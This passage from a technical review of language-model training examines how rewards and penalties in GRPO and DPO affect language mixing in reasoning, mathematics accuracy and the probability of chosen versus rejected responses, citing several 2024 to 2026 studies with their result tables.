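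reward for language = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

Language consistency declined during training without this reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave 500 competition mathematics problems to related models at different stages of training to find the stage at which mixing begins. The table shows results for Chinese prompts. On English prompts, each model switched languages in fewer than 1% of problems.

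| Model | Further training | Problems with a switch | Tokens in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and human preferences | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | rewards for correct answers | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | rewards for correct answers | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and human preferences | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | rewards for correct answers | 10.9% | 0.82% |
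| DeepSeek-R1 | as R1-Zero, plus SFT and a language reward | 27.1% | 0.38% |

Mixing was lowest after SFT and preference training, which Li and colleagues attribute to training on responses mostly in one language. It was higher in the models trained with rewards for correct answers. R1 switched languages in more problems than R1-Zero, even though R1 was trained with a language reward. But R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its tokens in the other language, and the reward measures that share, not the number of switches.

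Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of one training stage, because the models differ in other ways too. So Li and colleagues also followed a smaller model through reinforcement learning, and found that it mixed languages more as training went on. When the model gave several answers to the same problem, those that mixed languages tended to be more accurate, so GRPO reinforced them. It applied the negative signal to wrong answers, which were more often in a single language.

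Mixing languages can also help the model. When Li and colleagues blocked all English words in QwQ-32B-Preview's answers to Chinese prompts, its accuracy on one test fell by 5.6 percentage points. But blocking English improved its accuracy on problems from the Chinese university entrance examination. The 5.6-point drop may also come partly from the block itself, which forces the model away from the words it would normally write.

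Other studies found the same drift. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that reasoning reverts under GRPO to the language that dominated pretraining. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that mixing increases with task difficulty and occurs mainly in the reasoning, while final answers tend to stay in the user's language. *Think Natively* (2025) reports an extreme case: a small model trained without a language reward answered every question in English, and was more accurate than with the reward.

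A language reward can counteract this drift, but its effect depends on how developers combine it with the reward for correctness. Suppose they add the two rewards, and a correct answer earns 1 for correctness. If GRPO samples four correct answers, and one of them has 2% of its words in English, the three clean answers get a weight of +0.58 and the mixed one gets −1.73. But if the group has a clean correct answer, a mixed correct answer and two clean wrong ones, the weights are about +1.02, +0.98, −1 and −1. Training then reinforces the mixed answer almost as strongly as the clean correct one.

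When a language reward is added to the correctness reward, a correct answer reasoned entirely in English scores the same as a wrong answer reasoned entirely in Chinese. If the two rewards are multiplied instead, both answers score zero, because an answer has to be correct and in the right language to score anything. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a reward that is multiplied by a factor for the language and script of the reasoning. The developers trained two models with GRPO, first on arithmetic and then on a wider range of tasks. Both models learned to reason and answer in Cantonese, and the larger one's average benchmark score came within 1.2 points of the score of an earlier version that could not reliably do either.

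## What negative examples add in reasoning and preference training, and what they cost

Researchers have tested explicit negative signals more thoroughly in mathematics and general preference training than in language confusion. A wrong solution is like a stray English word in that SFT on good examples never trains on either but may leave both too probable. Unlike SFT, most methods that penalise wrong outputs also train on answers from the current model. GRPO does both, so when it beats SFT, either difference could be the reason.

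### Penalties and fresh samples as separate factors

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) separated the two. The paper uses "negative gradient" for any training term that multiplies the gradient of a response's likelihood by a negative number, which pushes that likelihood down. The experiments predate today's reasoning models, but their design is still useful. The table classifies the main methods. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an older reinforcement learning method that GRPO simplifies.

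| | Raises good responses only | Also pushes bad responses down |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of responses | SFT on chosen responses | DPO |
| Fresh samples from the current model | SFT on the best of several samples | PPO, on-policy DPO |

The researchers began with a toy problem in which each response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and has a known score. In one version, the starting model rarely produces the best responses, and in the other it already produces them often. They then built the same contrast with language models by rewarding either very short responses or responses of average length. Finally, they used real preference data, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback.

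To test fresh sampling, the researchers kept the loss fixed and varied how often the program drew new responses from the model. More frequent sampling helped when the goal was short responses, but made little difference when the goal was responses of average length. It also helped methods with no negative gradient, so fresh samples are useful even without a penalty on bad responses.

To test the penalty, they compared methods on the same fixed data. DPO clearly beat SFT trained on the chosen responses when the target was short responses, tied with it when the target was average length, and beat it on both real datasets. The cleanest comparison is in the toy problem, where they took SFT on the best samples and added only a term that lowers the likelihood of bad responses. This improved the results in both versions of the problem and closed the gap to IPO, a close relative of DPO. On-policy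 DPO, which combines on-policy sampling with the penalty, did best on the short-response tasks.

Penalties therefore help most when good answers are improbable under the starting model. In Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment, by contrast, the models already wrote largely in Korean at ordinary temperatures, and SFT was enough.

### Training only on right answers or only on wrong ones

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, compared versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on fresh samples, changing only which answers each version learned from. The model wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 competition problems. The researchers trained one version only on the correct answers, raising their probability, and another only on the incorrect ones, lowering theirs. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved on one attempt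 and at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

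On a single attempt at MATH, training on correct answers cut the error rate from 36.8% to 25.9%, and training on incorrect answers cut it to 24.3%. The model therefore got rid of nearly as many mistakes when nothing penalised them. The larger difference appears with many attempts, where training on correct answers left the model able to solve fewer problems than before. It had concentrated on a narrow set of solutions, much as models lose diversity under SFT. (AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.)

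Some of that narrowing may come from the experimental design. GRPO gives zero weight to a problem when every sampled answer is correct, but the positive-only version kept training on such problems at full weight. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer comparison on a smaller Qwen mathematics model, which kept GRPO's weights for the better answers and set the negative weights to zero. Average performance was 1.3% lower than with ordinary GRPO, so penalizing the worse answers helped only slightly.

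Training on incorrect answers can work because lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others. If a model finds two answers likely and training pushes down the wrong one, the right one gains most of the freed probability, provided it was already the next most likely. Zhu and colleagues describe negative training as refining a model's existing knowledge, not teaching it anything new. Their results with a second model, Qwen3-4B, fit this description. The model has a "thinking" mode, which solves 94.5% of MATH problems on one attempt, and a faster mode that doesn't write out its reasoning in a separate block. Training the faster mode on incorrect answers alone brought it to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO, while training it on correct answers alone brought no improvement.

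Both models come from Alibaba's Qwen series and were already strong at mathematics. A model that seldom has the right answer among its top candidates would gain less. Negative-only training also deteriorated after several hundred updates, while the version that also trained on correct answers, at one-tenth weight, did not.

### Plausible mistakes as training data

Hamdan and Yuret found much larger gains from wrong answers, but by a different route. They trained a second copy of the model to imitate incorrect answers, using the ordinary SFT loss. To answer a multiple-choice question, their program scores each option by

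log p(option | model trained on right answers) − log p(option | model trained on wrong answers)

and picks the highest. On the science questions, the subtraction brought Mistral 7B's accuracy to 81%, compared with 66% after SFT on right answers alone. Much of the gain came abruptly. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers, which is only eight more updates, added nearly 15 percentage points. The method worked about as well when the first model had no fine-tuning at all.

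Plausible wrong options from the same question worked best. But even answers from an unrelated test brought accuracy to 70%, which suggests that part of the benefit has nothing to do with learning from mistakes. The unrelated answers may have helped because subtracting a second model's score also cancels any preference for generally common wording. Hamdan and Yuret note that their combined model cannot easily generate text. Their experiment shows that wrong answers contain useful information, but not what happens when training lowers the probability of those answers within a single model.

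*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on the finding about plausible mistakes by training a separate model to produce wrong answers with convincing reasoning, which are then used for further training. It also surveys earlier methods that use wrong answers without penalizing them. For example, a teacher model can correct the answers to create positive examples, or the model can train on them normally with a label marking them as wrong. An improvement from using wrong answers therefore doesn't always come from an explicit negative signal.

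### How the effect of the penalty changes during training

A comparison of finished models cannot show when the penalty matters. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured its effect throughout training. They first trained a model to the end and recorded its answers to held-out prompts. Then they went back to earlier checkpoints and computed

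score = (gradient of the loss on those final answers) · (gradient of one part of the training loss)

Gradients add, so the researchers could score the positive and negative halves of a method's loss separately. A positive score for either half means that it was moving the model towards the answers the model eventually gave.

One study trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback. On new prompts of the same kind, the positive half of the training signal did most to move the model toward its final answers. On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the positive half did so early in training, but later the negative half did, while the positive half pushed the model away from those answers. A Qwen model showed a similar reversal. Removing either half during the phase when it pushed away from the final answers lowered the quality of the finished model, so the opposing push was useful.

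In GRPO and PPO, by contrast, the positive half consistently moved the model towards its final answers and the negative half moved it away, so the two nearly cancelled out. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative half keeps the model exploring alternatives. That would explain why models trained with penalties keep solving new problems on repeated attempts, but the score can't confirm it, because a final answer is only the answer the model gave when training ended and may be wrong.

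They used these results to vary the strength of the penalty over time. Their version of DPO starts with the positive half alone and gradually shifts to the negative half. One of their GRPO variants increases the penalty as the model solves more problems completely. These schedules improved average scores on preference, mathematics and tool-use tests over three runs each.

### The squeezing effect

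Penalizing a poorly chosen wrong answer can make a model worse. Suppose a model is asked to name the capital of Australia and starts its answer with "Sydney" 70% of the time, "Canberra" 20%, "The" 9% and "Perth" 1%. In a preference pair, "Canberra" is the chosen answer and "Perth" the rejected one. The part of a DPO update that penalizes the rejected answer is an SFT step on that answer with the signs reversed, so a step of size 1 lowers the logit of "Perth" by 0.99 and raises that of "Sydney" by 0.70. The table assumes, as before, that training can change the logits freely.

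| First word | Before | Push "Perth" down | SFT on "Canberra" | Both | Push "Sydney" down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 70.0% | 80.3% | 39.3% | 52.3% | 59.5% |
| Canberra | 20.0% | 13.9% | 50.3% | 40.7% | 28.0% |
| The | 9.0% | 5.6% | 9.3% | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Perth | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Penalising "Perth" frees less than one percentage point of probability, but "Sydney" gains ten. The rest comes from "Canberra" and "The", which lose probability even though they were not penalised. In this squeezing effect, Ren and Sutherland prove that the most probable remaining output always gains. They also show that the effect is stronger when the penalised output is unlikely and when the model already concentrates its probability on a few outputs.

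The fourth and fifth columns show another drawback. SFT on "Canberra" alone lowers the logit of "Sydney" by 0.70, through the softmax. The penalty on "Perth" raises it by the same amount, so the explicit negative signal cancels the implicit one on "Sydney", the model's most common mistake. If the rejected answer were "Sydney" instead, the combined step would bring "Canberra" to 60% and "Sydney" down to 29%.

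The unlikelihood loss avoids most of this problem because its gradient shrinks for unlikely tokens. It would lower the logit of "Perth" by only 0.01. DPO's penalty weakens once the chosen and rejected responses are far enough apart, but it does not depend on whether the rejected response was ever likely.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in real models by running DPO after SFT and tracking many kinds of response. The chosen responses, the rejected ones and paraphrases of both all lost probability. To find where that probability went, they recorded the log-probability of the model's top choice at every position in each chosen response. Summed over a response, it rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. If the responses averaged 100 tokens, the typical probability of the top choice would have risen from 0.32 to 0.53.

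These top choices are separate predictions after prefixes from the chosen response, so they need not form a sentence together. A rise in their probability also doesn't show whether they were good. Ren and Sutherland suggest that growing confidence in them could make a model repeat itself. Tajwar and colleagues describe the same concentration of probability as an advantage, since it helps a model settle quickly on one good answer. Both views can be right, depending on whether the model's most probable answer is good.

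### When the chosen response loses probability

In the table, training on "Canberra" and against "Perth" still made "Canberra" more probable. With real models, this kind of training often makes the chosen response less probable. Tajwar and colleagues saw this with Pythia on AlpacaFarm, where DPO made both the chosen and rejected responses less probable. With Mistral on UltraFeedback, DPO made the chosen responses more probable and the rejected ones less probable, possibly because the model was larger and the two responses in each pair differed more. In both experiments, SFT on the chosen responses made the chosen and rejected responses more probable.

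Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the chosen response. They reproduced it in a very simple setting, training on one prompt at a time with one-token answers. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

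| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen answer | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |

The shift in the last row is harmless, because the probability moved to another way of writing the same answer. In the other rows, some of the probability moved to answers with a different or opposite meaning.

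Shared parameters can explain this, but logits that could each be adjusted independently cannot. All the logits depend on the same hidden state, so a training step that changes the hidden state changes all of them. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so any feature the two tokens share cancels out.

Suppose the hidden state is (4, −1) and a step adds the difference between "No" and "Never", which is (0.5, 1). The new hidden state is (4.5, 0).

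| Answer | Vector | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, −1) | 5 | 67% | 4.5 | 47% |
| Never | (0.5, −2) | 4 | 24% | 2.25 | 5% |
| Yes | (1, 1) | 3 | 9% | 4.5 | 47% |

The second number in each vector stands for agreement. "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving away from "Never" means moving towards agreement, and "Yes" gains the most probability. Training has widened the gap between "No" and "Never", as DPO is designed to do, and the loss has fallen.

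Razin and colleagues found the same problem with full responses when they used DPO to train two chat models to refuse harmful requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a second model marked refusals as better. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal over another. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

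GRPO has a milder form of the problem. Deng, Ren and colleagues took single GRPO steps on individual mathematics problems and measured how the probability of the correct answers changed. Many gained little, and in one model a substantial share became less likely. The gains were usually much larger without the penalty on wrong answers. The worst cases were problems where the "wrong" answers were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format. Penalising such an answer also penalises the valid steps it shares with the correct ones. Yet the penalty increased the gain for some problems, and removing it lowered overall performance. A smaller gain in the probability of known correct answers therefore does not necessarily make a model worse.

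### Limiting or anchoring the penalty

The most direct remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which keeps pushing up the probability of the chosen response. Pang and colleagues' DPO runs in mathematics beat SFT only with this term. It also prevented the fall in refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

Choosing better pairs raised refusal rates further. Razin and colleagues add up the model's hidden states over all the positions in the chosen response, giving a vector S₊, and do the same for the rejected one, giving S₋. Their similarity score is

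S₊ · S₋ − |S₊|²

When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, displacement increased with the group's score, without exception. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores worked better than training on all the pairs with an SFT term.

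Ren and Sutherland weakened the squeezing effect by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This first makes the rejected responses more probable, so DPO then penalizes responses the model might actually produce. With ChatGPT as the judge, the new model's answers beat those of a model trained the usual way in 47% of comparisons before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as the judge, the win rate rose from 47% to 60%. After six passes, both rates had fallen.

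Another approach ties the size of the penalty to the model's confidence. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, start from a weakness of GRPO, which learns nothing from a problem when all the sampled answers are wrong. In their GRPO run with Llama-3.1-8B and 16 answers per problem, this happened with nearly 45% of problems early on and about 35% at the end. They give each wrong answer the reward

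−p / (D − p)

where p is its probability and D is an estimate of the problem's difficulty, between 0 and 1. With D = 1, this is the same weight that the unlikelihood loss puts on the gradient of log p. Wrong answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 get rewards of −1, −0.11 and −0.01.

GRPO then subtracts the group average, which is −0.37 here, so the second and third answers get positive weights and training makes them more likely, although they are wrong. In a group with no correct answer, the method moves probability from the model's most likely wrong answer to less likely ones. The aim is to find a correct answer later through exploration. The method beat GRPO at every number of attempts with both models tested, and the gains were largest on the hardest problems.

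Deng, Ren and colleagues instead reduce the penalty on particular tokens in the wrong answers. They use the correct answers in each group to find the tokens whose penalty would most lower the probability of those correct answers. These tokens are often key reasoning steps. Reducing their penalty improved on GRPO in mathematics tests with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

### Conditions for a safe and useful penalty

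A common recommendation is to penalise only answers that the current model wrote. This on-policy sampling limits how far training pushes down unlikely tokens, because the model rarely samples them. Penalising a sampled token of probability p lowers its logit by 1 − p for a step of size 1, but the model samples that token only a fraction p of the time, so the average reduction is p(1 − p). That is 0.21 for a token with probability 0.3 and about 0.001 for one with probability 0.001. With a fixed dataset, training applies the full reduction of 1 − p every time the example comes up. Tajwar and colleagues' results also support using fresh samples.

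On-policy data is not sufficient, though. The models in Razin and colleagues' experiment wrote the refusals themselves. Nor is it strictly necessary, because DPO on clearly different responses that other models wrote and people labelled caused no displacement or loss of refusals. In that experiment, how much the two responses differed mattered more than who wrote them. Zan and colleagues' translation models also benefited from penalties on artificial examples, but they were trained with the gentler unlikelihood loss.

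The evidence is stronger for penalising only outputs with a substantial probability. The softmax calculation, the benefit of SFT on both responses and the success of confidence-based rewards all support this. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to tool-using agents and finds that penalties do more harm when the wrong response is improbable or resembles a correct one. On-policy samples can still include such responses.

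Squeezing may be less dangerous for stray words in a Korean reply than in the "Sydney" example. When an English word has a probability of 0.1%, the most likely word is usually Korean, so penalising the English word would mostly move probability to that word from other Korean words. The reply would lose variety but stay in Korean. When the English word is the most likely one, penalising it makes the alternatives more likely, as in the table's last column.

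It is less certain whether a penalty has to target the position where the error starts. Zhu and colleagues penalised every token of each incorrect solution and still obtained some of the best results in their comparison. But the token-level method of Deng, Ren and colleagues improved on uniform penalties. TLPO, which acts only at the first wrong-language token, also did better than DPO and ORPO at keeping replies in one language.

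Penalizing only the first wrong token also avoids a problem that DPO can cause in mixed-language replies. Suppose the rejected reply is identical to the chosen Korean one except for one English word in the middle. DPO's pushes cancel on the tokens before that word, because both replies have the same tokens after the same prefixes. At the English word, DPO raises the probability of the Korean alternative and lowers that of the English word, as intended. But it also lowers the probability of the Korean words that follow the English one, which bring the reply back into Korean. Shared parameters may offset this, since the same words gain probability in the chosen reply.
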